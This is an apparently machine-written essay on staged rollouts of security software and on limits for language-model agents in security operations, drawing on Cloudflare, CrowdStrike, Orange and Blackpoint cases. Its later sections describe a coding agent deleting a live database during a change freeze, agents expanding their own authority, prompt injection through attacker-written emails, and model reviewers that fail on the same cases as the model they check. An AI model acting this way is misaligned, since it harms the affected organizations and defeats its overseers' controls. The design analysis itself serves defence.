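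Installing a rule on 100 machines gives 100 chances to see a crash, but it is a much weaker test of an action that the rule rarely triggers. The organization in the earlier example had 10 proposed isolations a day. If these are spread evenly over 10,000 machines, a group of 100 will average one every ten days, and a one-week trial has about an even chance of including none. Rare actions therefore need a larger first group or a longer stage.

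### When to advance, pause or reverse

Teams should decide the conditions before the rollout starts, because afterwards it is tempting to explain away a bad sign. These are possible conditions for automatic isolation, starting with 2,000 laptops:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Advance | Analysts have checked at least 20 isolations and found none wrongful |
| Pause | Help-desk calls rise without explanation, or monitoring stops working |
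| Reverse | The software isolates a healthy machine, or isolated machines cannot reconnect |

At one isolation per 1,000 machines per day, this stage would take about ten days. If all 20 isolations were correct, the team could say with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is at most 14 percent. The team should therefore treat the next stage as a test too and keep checking the results.

Cloudflare requires each team that owns a service to define how it measures success and failure, how it rolls out changes, and how it responds to a failure. If a step fails, the deployment system automatically starts reversing the change. Some services tolerate so few errors that false alarms may stop a good release, but the delay is usually less harmful than an outage. The agencies' deployment guide also suggests an emergency stop. Stopping a rollout leaves the fault on machines that already have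 it, so a team may also need to reverse the change.

### Faults that escape the first group

Many faults depend on a particular configuration. Suppose an update crashes only the 100 machines, out of 10,000, that run an old payroll program. If the update goes first to 100 machines chosen at random, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them runs the program. But organizations rarely choose at random. The chance is zero if the first group consists of volunteers from the IT department and all the payroll machines are in finance.

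Random selection is likely to miss very rare machines. If the organization has three domain controllers, a random group of 100 has only a 3 percent chance of including one. Picking at least one machine of every important kind works better. CISA, the FBI and ACSC tell software makers to consider operating systems, hardware brands, firmware, connection speeds and geography as well as the number of devices. Covering 40 known configurations takes only 40 machines, although combinations of them can still cause unexpected problems.

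Shared services cause a different kind of failure. Suppose a new rule makes every machine contact the login server once a minute, and the server can handle 4,000 extra requests a minute. The rollout succeeds at 100 machines and at 1,000, but at 10,000 it overloads the server, and even machines without the rule can't log in. The team could have predicted this by measuring the load per machine and multiplying it by the final number of machines.

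A staged rollout can miss a fault in code that doesn't run until later. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on its June 2025 cloud outage. On May 29, Google had added new checks to Service Control, which enforces quotas, and released them region by region. The faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. On June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the regional databases and spread worldwide within seconds, and the new code crashed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares the release to placing land mines across regions, because the failure came two weeks later.

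Google's remedy was a feature flag, a switch that lets a team install new code before turning it on. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging. A team using a flag still has to run the new code at each stage, with unusual inputs as well as normal ones.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

A staged change can also feed into a system that isn't staged. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, gives an example from the company he runs. Its bot-detection model relied on a file listing the traits of web requests to examine. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new file, which Cloudflare sent to its whole network.

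On November 18, engineers were gradually changing permissions on the database. The query returned duplicate entries when it ran on the parts they had updated, and the list grew from about 60 traits to more than 200. The software routing customers' traffic could accept at most 200, so it failed. Although the permissions change had reached only part of the database, each file containing the oversized list went to every server.

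Some of the files were still good, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and staff initially suspected an attack. On servers with older software, web pages still loaded, but every visitor got a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many real people. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the outage began.

### Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025

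The December outage began when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from the React flaw by inspecting more of each request. Engineers raised the inspection limit through a gradual deployment system, which let them notice early that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger limit.

The engineers then bypassed staging to deal with that problem. Cloudflare explains that they didn't need the test tool at the time, so they switched it off through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds.

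They followed the standard procedure and, for the first time, applied the killswitch to an "execute" rule, the one that ran the test rules. The killswitch correctly made the servers skip the test rules. But the code that ran next tried to read results for every "execute" rule, and it failed because this one had none.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change begins to spread, and errors start |
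| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts go off, and staff declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Staff reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The error affected only customers who were still on the older server software and used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. They accounted for 28 percent of the traffic. The replacement software, written in the programming language Rust, didn't have the error. Cloudflare had moved only some customers to it, and this partial migration happened to limit the damage.

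Cloudflare's typical rule actions are block, log and skip, and a fourth is "execute". Testing the killswitch with all of them would have taken four tests. A short list of actions therefore doesn't make a system safe unless someone tests every action with every control that can stop, delay, simulate or undo it. Cisco's sensor has 16 actions, so testing them with five such controls would take 80 tests, which is tedious but feasible. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) supports killswitches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail.

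A killswitch must work quickly when a rule is harming customers. The test tool was not harming anyone, so the engineers could have switched it off gradually.

Surfing Complexity also warns against reading too much into two major outages close together, because random events often cluster. Their timing alone is therefore not good evidence that Cloudflare was becoming less reliable. But the company found the same weakness behind both outages, which was that a configuration change could reach the entire network at once.

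### Cloudflare's repairs

Cloudflare had staged its software releases for years but not its configuration changes, even though a setting can break a server as thoroughly as new code can. On December 19, 2025, it promised to stage configuration changes too, with most of the work due by the end of March 2026.

In spring 2026, Cloudflare said it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. Its new system, Snapstone, packages configuration changes, releases them gradually, monitors the results, and reverses them if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for a data file like the one in November or a switch like the one in December. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some still do.

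The company also changed how servers handle an unreadable file. Where possible, servers keep using the last good version. If they have none, they either let traffic through with reduced functionality or stop it, depending on which is safer for that product.

Security controls kept Cloudflare staff from the tools they needed during the 2025 outages, as they had in 2019. The company has since set up backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practiced the emergency procedures on April 7, 2026. It also wrote mandatory engineering rules. AI reviewers check code against them and flag possible violations for additional human review.

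Cloudflare's claim that the repairs would have prevented the two failures is plausible, because the repairs address those failures directly. They don't show how the network will cope with a different kind of mistake, and one occurred during the repair work. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an attempt to automate a risky manual task. Some customers use their own blocks of internet addresses with Cloudflare, and staff had removed these by hand when customers asked. The new software was supposed to request a list of blocks awaiting removal, but it left one value in the request empty, and the server returned every customer's blocks.

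The software began to delete all 4,306 blocks. In 50 minutes it withdrew about 1,100 of them, making many customers' services unreachable, before an engineer stopped it. At that pace, withdrawing the rest would have taken about another two and a half hours. Restoring everything took until 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the deletions began. The tests had covered removal at a customer's request but not a program that deletes data on its own.

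Deletion was a familiar action and would have been correct for the right targets. The harm was limited because the software worked through its list gradually. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that stops changes made too quickly or too broadly. For example, a limit of 20 deletions per hour without approval would have stopped this program after 20, even if nobody had detected the bug.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 19, 2024

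The security company CrowdStrike caused a far larger failure with a single update to its Falcon sensor, which monitors laptops and servers and can block attacks on them. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) reports that the update disabled more than 8.5 million Windows devices, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

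CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between detection rules that could specify 21 values to match and sensor code that supplied only 20. CrowdStrike added this type of rule in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to communicate.

The mismatch did no harm as long as each rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, for the twenty-first value. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard there, and so did the first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers. On July 19, it sent two more rules, one of which required a specific twenty-first value. The program that checked new rules was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it accepted the rule. The sensor then tried to read a value that didn't exist. Because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the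 operating system, the error crashed the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company had relied partly on four successful releases of the same type in March and April. Four successes are weak evidence. Even if the releases had been independent random trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 53 percent. None of the four had used a specific twenty-first value, so they did not test the part that failed.

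CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and other customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it classed detection rules as configuration, so it sent them to everyone without those stages, sometimes 10 to 12 times a day. The July 19 update began at 04:09 UTC. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but that didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. By July 29, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

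Staging the rollout, starting with ten ordinary Windows machines, would probably have revealed the fault, because it crashed a machine the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of communication between programs. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the devices that eventually failed, and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a canary group, then to successively wider groups. After each expansion, it waits and checks for crashes, slow performance and surges in false alarms, and it can reverse the update. It also corrected the number of values, made the sensor check for missing values, and now tests every field with non-wildcard criteria.

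### Urgent protections

The argument for sending protection everywhere at once is strongest during an attack, because every machine waiting for its stage remains exposed. A staged rollout can also help attackers. CISA, the FBI and the ACSC warn that attackers study released fixes to find the flaws behind them, then look for systems without the fix. Once the first group receives an update, the remaining machines may have less time before they are attacked.

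Suppose an organization has 10,000 machines, one urgent update in 1,000 is faulty, and a faulty update costs $500 for each machine it reaches. If installing each update on 100 machines first would reveal any fault, staging saves an average of 0.001 × 9,900 × $500, or about $5,000, per update. If attackers break into one unprotected machine every two hours and each break-in costs $5,000, an hour's delay costs $2,500, so staging is worthwhile if it takes less than about two hours.

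The figures are invented, but they show that a rollout can be staged and still be fast. Many crashes appear within minutes, so a 15-minute first stage can catch the worst faults with little delay. If one in 100 hurried updates is faulty, the break-even delay rises to about 20 hours. Trend Micro ships its most urgent rules ready to block, which makes more sense with a short first stage.

A vendor also has reason to be more cautious than a single customer, because when thousands of organizations fail together, they compete for the same repair staff, and their suppliers may be down too. The Record cites an estimate that the CrowdStrike outage would cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5.4 billion.

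The changes that caused these outages don't support the case for instant deployment. CrowdStrike intended its update to collect data about possible new attack techniques, and Cloudflare's December change switched off a tool nobody needed. A server using a bot-detection file from ten minutes earlier would probably have detected nearly as many bots, although Prince argues that Cloudflare must update the file rapidly because attackers change tactics quickly. Cloudflare concludes in its own plan that near-instant deployment is often useful but rarely necessary.

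According to CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy* documentation, customers can assign groups of machines to early access or general release, and delay general releases by up to 72 hours. They can also pause some kinds of content completely, but not the kind CrowdStrike considers critical to the system. One example of a cautious policy delays updates to sensor operations by 72 hours but delivers rapid-response allow and block lists without delay. Customers who wait benefit from other customers' testing, so the arrangement works only if enough varied customers accept updates early.

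### Staging an agent's actions

Staging can limit the number of machines at risk even if nobody can list the possible actions. If a language-model agent in the first stage of a rollout has an account with rights on only 100 of a company's 10,000 laptops, it can't directly run a harmful command on the rest. The limit fails if the agent can also change something the laptops share, such as a router or a group policy, because it could then disconnect the whole company. Designers therefore have to match the account's permissions to the rollout group, which they can do without predicting the agent's commands.

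It is much harder to predict what an agent will do in the next stage than what a playbook will do. A playbook that has blocked domains correctly 300 times will mostly block more domains, whereas an agent may solve 300 problems with 200 different commands, many of which it uses only once.

The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If an agent has taken 300 actions and 120 types occurred only once, the chance that its next action will be of a new type is about 120/300, or 40 percent. For a playbook that has made each of its four changes many times, the estimate is zero.

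The estimate is valid only if the next stage resembles the last one, which isn't true when a rollout moves from laptops to servers. Someone also has to decide which commands count as the same type. Commands to block two different addresses are clearly the same type, but two scripts that differ by one line could have completely different effects.

A team could require the agent to get approval for any type of action that had not already worked in an earlier stage. The results of each stage would then better predict those of the next, but the team would have to maintain both a list of actions allowed without approval and software that could reliably recognize them.

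## Language-model agents and open-ended actions

A playbook sets out the software's actions before an incident, whereas a language-model agent chooses its actions during one. Its designers give it a set of tools and a goal, such as finding out whether someone has stolen an account. The model reads the alert, picks a tool and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next tool. The cycle continues until the model reaches a conclusion or uses up its allotted time or steps.

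Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, borrows a distinction from robotics between automation, which means carrying out predefined tasks, and autonomy, which means adapting to situations the designers never programmed. An older web scanner checks every page for known flaws, while an agent can pick the part of a site that looks weakest, write an attack for it and interpret the result.

An agent could handle changes that a playbook's author did not anticipate. In the fourth step of the phishing playbook, for example, if the log vendor renames a field, the search returns an empty list and the playbook closes the ticket. An agent might detect that the search returns no logins for any user, look up the new field name and rewrite the query. But the same agent might also take a harmful action that nobody anticipated, such as restarting the logging server in the middle of an attack because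 it concluded that the server was broken.

Designers can limit what an agent can do separately from how often it must consult its user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish agency, which is what the agent can do and depends largely on its tools, from autonomy, which is how far it can act without consulting its user. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has the reverse. Buyers can therefore infer little about how much damage a product could do from its advertised level of autonomy.

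### 3.2 million sequences

Suppose an agent has 20 tools and makes five tool calls in a row. It has 20 choices at each step, so there are 20⁵, or 3,200,000, possible sequences, compared with nine routes through the phishing playbook. If the agent can also aim every tool at any of 10,000 machines, each step has 200,000 options and there are about 3.2 × 10²⁶ sequences.

The count overstates the problem, because most of an agent's tools usually only read data. Suppose 15 of the 20 read data and five change something. Ignoring the reads, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 possible sequences of zero to five changes. If the designers make the agent stop for review after two changes, only 31 sequences remain, and a team could discuss them all in an afternoon.

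The team can learn from those 31 sequences what the agent might do, but not when. An agent resets a password when the model evaluates the evidence as sufficient, and that evaluation may depend on the order of the agent's searches or on a sentence in an email.

### Putting a list back

Most designers limit the model's choices again, most simply by giving it a fixed set of tools with typed arguments, which accept only values of a specified kind. An "isolate laptop" tool might require the identifier of a laptop in the company's inventory and a duration of one to 24 hours. Software checks both values before the tool runs, so the model can still pick the wrong laptop, but it can't use the tool to isolate a server or to isolate a laptop indefinitely.

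Designers can also have the agent write a plan and let a conventional playbook engine run it. The engine accepts only steps it supports and can enforce their order. The plan is complete before anything runs, so a person or a program can review all of it first.

Some commercial products come close to this. Technology Record's *BlinkOps and Microsoft Sentinel* describes agents from the automation company BlinkOps that investigate unusual activity by service accounts, the accounts that programs use. The agents look up the account's privileges and recent sign-in checks, then offer options such as removing a role or resetting the password. Once the SOC approves one, BlinkOps carries it out. ServiceNow's general-purpose workflow software lets customers mix fixed steps with steps in which a model reasons, and add human approval at any point. The agents in BDO's *Advancing AI Powered SecOps* prepare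 a ticket with the likely extent of the problem and a proposed response, and analysts decide what to do.

A finished plan can go out of date. If the second step reveals that the attacker has moved to another account, the remaining steps deal with the wrong account. The agent then has to write a new plan, and somebody has to review it. An agent that rewrites its plan after every result is choosing one step at a time again, with the added work of writing and reviewing a full plan each time.

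### A maximum level for each class of action

A third approach is to decide, class by class, how much an agent may do without asking. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts the ten-step scale of automation into five levels, from L0 (a person does everything) to L4 (the machine acts, and people hear about it afterwards or not at all). The important boundary is between L2, where a person approves each action, and L3, where the machine acts within limits a person has set in advance, while people can halt it and later check a sample of what it did.

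Ghanem calls those limits an action envelope. An action falls inside the envelope if the organization can reverse it within a tolerable time and its possible harm is limited. Any other action requires approval. If there isn't time to get approval, the machine can't take the action, even if it would have stopped the attack.

To place an action, an organization considers how bad a mistake would be, how quickly it could undo one, how urgent the decision is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. Ghanem applies these criteria to some typical defensive actions:

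| Action | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|
| Add context to alerts and rank them | L4 |
| Block a source, with automatic expiry | L3 |
| Isolate a production machine | L3 if the organization has tested automatic restoration, otherwise L2 |
| Retrain a detection model on new data | People authorize it first, then L2 |
| Change the envelope or disable a security control | Always a human decision |

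The last row prevents an agent from expanding its own authority. Without it, an agent could edit the limits and then take an action they had prohibited.

The criteria sometimes conflict. Blocking an address qualifies for L3 because it is urgent and easy to reverse. But attackers can forge addresses, and if no independent check exists, the same block also meets the condition for L1, where the machine only advises. An urgent, irreversible action with a good independent check can meet one of the conditions for L3, although the definition of L3 allows only reversible actions. Organizations that adopt the scheme would need to decide which rule takes precedence.

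Ghanem acknowledges that he ran no experiment. One of his four hypotheses is that, when there are many actions to review, checking a sample of those inside an envelope will catch more mistakes than asking people to approve each one. This is plausible, given how readily analysts accept AI verdicts, but untested. The best results he cites for unsupervised systems come from a 2025 DARPA contest, where the systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 percent of those they found. These results are weak evidence about live response, because the systems were repairing code in a competition, where a mistake could not cut off a hospital. Malatji (2025), in *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, proposes a simpler scale with three grades of autonomy, which has also not been tested on a live network.

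### A command line on the menu

Suppose 19 of an agent's 20 tools have typed arguments and the twentieth, "run command", accepts any text. That one tool makes the agent's range of actions open-ended. The "isolate laptop" tool can't isolate a server, for example, but the agent can do so by running a command that changes the server's firewall. The limits built into the other 19 tools apply only when the agent uses those tools. The agent also writes its commands during the incident, so nobody can review them in advance as they can a playbook's fixed scripts.

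Restricting the tool to a list of approved commands helps less than one might expect, because harmless uses of a program can share a command name with destructive ones. The Unix program "find" searches for files, but it also has an option that deletes every file it finds and another that runs a different program on each of them. Whoever writes the list has to know the options of every program on it. It is usually easier to limit the account that runs the command, for instance to read-only access.

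Written instructions are an even weaker control. Ghanem recounts a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a declared freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a snapshot. Afterwards, the vendor separated test data from live data, improved its undo function and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, all of which work even if the agent ignores instructions.

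Attackers add to the danger because a SOC agent routinely reads text they may have written, such as emails, file names and web requests. Some of that text may contain instructions addressed to the agent. If the agent follows them, the attacker can cause a wrongful block or lock someone out through typed tools alone, and may be able to run commands inside the company if the agent has a command line.

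### The system at Orange

Orange, the French telecom operator, has built a group of agents to protect its 5G core, the central systems that connect phones to the network. Willem Berroubache, an Orange security architect, describes the agents in *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) and in InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*. CNCF, the foundation that oversees much of the software the agents run on, published the first.

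A small statistical model scores the incoming measurements and passes only the unusual ones to a triage agent, which classifies them. One agent then writes a detection rule for the new pattern while another proposes a way to contain the threat. A reviewer agent decides whether to carry out each proposal, reject it or send it to an analyst. The agent that proposes containment can read the state of the network but can't act on it. Network rules also restrict which agents can reach which tools, and adding a tool to an agent's list requires a reviewed change to a central file.

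The reviewer doesn't rely on a language model's opinion of what is safe. It submits each proposal to a policy written as ordinary program code, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The published sample of that code has three action types, each with its own limits:

| Action type | Most customer traffic it may put at risk | Minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a detection rule | 0.5% | 0.7 |
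| Carry out a containment | 0.2% | 0.9 |
| Change a configuration | 0.3% | 0.8 |

Under this policy, a containment action with a confidence of 0.95 that puts 0.1 percent of traffic at risk runs without approval if it is reversible and its target isn't on a list of sensitive equipment. With a confidence of 0.85, it goes to an analyst. If it puts 0.3 percent of traffic at risk, the sample code rejects it, although elsewhere Berroubache sends such proposals to an analyst. Rejecting a proposal without sending it to an analyst could leave nobody dealing with a real attack.

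Using code for the final check avoids a problem that Ghanem analyzes. When one model reviews another, both may fail on the same cases. The share of cases in which a mistake gets past both is

(error rate of the first) × (miss rate of the second) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far their failures coincide. Suppose the first model makes a mistake in 10 percent of cases and the second would miss a mistake in 10 percent of cases. If the failures are unrelated, the covariance is zero and 1 percent of cases go wrong. If both models fail on exactly the same cases, the covariance is 9 percent and 10 percent go wrong, so the second model has contributed nothing.

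Orange's policy doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the agent that proposes an action also estimates its own confidence and the share of traffic at risk. If the agent estimates that share at 0.1 percent for an action that would cut off 5 percent of customers, the code approves the action. Orange could reduce this risk by calculating the share from a map of the network. It already does something similar for configuration changes, where the reviewer, never the proposing agent, records whether a change is valid.

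Two of the three action types are open-ended. "Deploy a detection rule" covers any rule the model can write, and even a rule that only logs its matches can cause an outage, as one did at Cloudflare in July 2019. A sample task message requires the rule-writing agent to supply test cases and keep false positives below 0.5 percent. On a network with 1,000,000 legitimate sessions a day, that would still allow nearly 5,000 false alarms a day. The same agent writes both the rule and the tests, so the tests are likely to reflect its misunderstandings.

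"Change a configuration" is broader still, and Orange adds a separate check on the result. Berroubache explains that an agent asked to fix a connection problem will often loosen a network policy until the problem goes away, inadvertently letting in everyone else too. One sample rule therefore rejects any policy whose list of permitted sources is empty, because the underlying software treats an empty list as permission for all. This check works no matter how the agent arrived at the change. But the rule only counts the entries on the list, so a single entry covering every IPv4 address would pass and let in nearly the same traffic.

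By the operator's own measurements, incident detection and response times each fell by about 40 percent. The agents wrote more than 80 detection rules, which people spot-checked, and the human work per rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes. That saves some 220 hours over 80 rules, or five to six working weeks, not counting the time people spent writing the policy, which Berroubache says he underestimated.

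These figures are mostly about writing rules. Berroubache doesn't report how many containments ran without approval or how many were wrongful. The rollout was still under way in June 2026. He would now add an auditor that checks whether each action had the intended effect. He also advises treating any safety limit as insufficient if nobody has tried to break it.

### Blackpoint's account agent

Blackpoint Cyber monitors networks for firms that manage other companies' IT. In July 2026 it released an agent that contains stolen Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts without waiting for a person. According to the company's *The Clock Is Ticking*, the agent suspends the account, forces a password reset, disrupts open sessions and logs its reasoning. It acts only when it recognizes certain patterns with enough confidence, such as a suspicious login or email-sorting rule, and it sends everything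 else to an analyst.

Despite its name, this agent has about as many ways to intervene as the phishing playbook. In Feng and colleagues' terms, it has a lot of autonomy but little agency. It can lock the wrong person out of their email, which is annoying but usually easy to reverse. None of its announced actions can disconnect a server.

Blackpoint Cyber (2026) reports an average time to contain an attack of under two minutes and a fastest time of 21 seconds. These are the vendor's own figures, and it gives no error rate. It also described the training data differently in two announcements issued on the same day, citing nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches in one, and millions of accounts and thousands of breaches in the other.

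Blackpoint introduced the agent in a more reassuring way. The model first ran alongside human analysts, without acting, until its recommendations consistently matched theirs. A company of this size can run such a trial quickly. Blackpoint says it disrupted a compromised account every 18 minutes on average in 2025, or 80 a day. If the model made a recommendation in each case, 3,000 comparisons would take about 38 days. But the model keeps retraining on analysts' decisions, so the version acting today differs from the one that passed the trial. At 80 suspensions a day, a 1 percent error rate would lock out almost one innocent person a day.

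### Investigating and acting

Surveys often count AI that reads logs and AI that disables accounts as the same kind of adoption. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells software that investigates alerts. 39 percent of respondents used AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and 39 percent used it for autonomous investigations, which may produce only a report.

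Prophet Security, which also sells an AI investigator, asked more precisely what the AI may do. Of the 250 people in its survey, 40 percent said their SOC was running AI. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, breaks down the authority those users give it:

| What the AI may do | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Read and sort alerts only | 13% |
| Recommend actions for people to carry out | 44% |
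| Carry out low-risk actions itself | 30% |
| Carry out low- and medium-risk actions itself | 13% |
| Act without any supervision | 0% |

43 percent of the users, or about 17 percent of everyone surveyed, let AI change something without approval. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), from another vendor, found a similar 14 percent, and another 70 percent let AI act once a person approves. The two surveys agree fairly well, though "low-risk" could mean anything from tagging a ticket to isolating a laptop. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that 86 percent don't allow even small repairs without human oversight. Its other percentages match Darktrace's exactly, so it appears to be reporting the same survey, with the 86 percent being everyone outside Darktrace's 14 percent.

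Answers also vary by job. In Darktrace's survey, 18 percent of chief information security officers said their AI could act independently, compared with 9 percent of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how advanced their systems are. The analysts' answers are probably more accurate, because they work with the tools.

Vendors' figures for the share of alerts that are never investigated vary even more. Dropzone AI's survey found 55 percent and Prophet's found an average of 28 percent, and both companies benefit when the number is high.

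There is better evidence for using AI to investigate alerts than for letting it act on them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts who used Dropzone AI's product on simulated alerts were 45 to 61 percent faster and 22 to 29 percent more accurate than those without it. According to Business Wire, the researchers randomly assigned the 148 participants to the two groups and scored their work against model answers written by experts. Dropzone is a member of the Alliance, which says the company did not influence the content.

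The participants were investigating, however, and a correct investigation doesn't guarantee a sensible response, as the wrongful containments in the OpenSec trials showed.

### The dispute over listed actions

Some vendors argue that lists of approved responses are outdated. Aubley, who runs Sevii, a company that sells autonomous defense software, writes in *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) that teams spend months on playbooks that are probably obsolete by the time they work. He wants AI to reason out a response without waiting for human approval at every step. In *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, posted in November 2026, Microsoft warns that AI lets attackers find and exploit flaws at machine speed, and proposes a defense that also uses agents, under central rules.

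Speed is an argument for automation because attackers can spread before an analyst looks at an alert. Kohgadai reports that an alert waits an average of 55 minutes for an analyst, who then needs about 75 minutes to investigate it. He cites CrowdStrike's finding that criminals take an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine they break into, and that the fastest took 27 seconds.

But nearly all of the 130-minute delay comes from waiting and investigating, not from the list of actions. An agent that did both in two minutes would lose no time by choosing its response from a list, and it might save some, since picking "disable account" is quicker than writing a script to do it. Blackpoint's 21-second containment used listed actions. The need for speed is a good reason to automate investigation and drop some approvals, but not to give an agent a command line.

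The complaint that lists are too narrow is harder to answer, but it applies more to the order of the steps than to the actions themselves. Attack techniques change constantly, so a fixed sequence written for last year's attack may well fail this year. The basic responses change much more slowly. Disabling a stolen account, for example, works however the attacker stole it. A team can therefore keep its list of actions and let the agent decide which to use and when, which provides much of the flexibility Aubley wants.

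Aubley's proposal in "It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash" limits agents more than the title suggests. Customers set policies for each class of machine, such as workstations or production servers. The software repairs low-risk machines automatically, but people must approve isolating, restarting or patching valuable ones, and the agents follow a response plan written by the customer. Ghanem would agree in most cases about which of these actions to automate and which need approval. The two mainly disagree about how much to automate.

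That leaves attacks that no listed action can stop, as when the federal EINSTEIN system could filter email but not web traffic. Whether to give an agent broader powers for these cases depends on how common they are and how much damage the agent might do with those powers. Suppose an organization faces 20 serious attacks a year, the listed actions can stop 18 of them, and each of the other two does $100,000 of damage before a person steps in. Giving the agent a command line that let it stop both would save $200,000 a year. If the worst accident the agent could cause with the command line would cost $1,000,000, granting access would save money overall only if such accidents happened less than once every five years.

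Few organizations could estimate that accident rate from experience, and waiting for accidents to measure it would mean accepting the damage they cause. They could instead test the same agent on the same simulated incidents with five tools, then with 20, then with a command line, and count the attacks it contained and the harmless things it broke each time. In the meantime, they could let the agent write unlisted commands but require a person to approve each one. Two such requests a year would not cause approval fatigue, although a new script is hard to review in a hurry.
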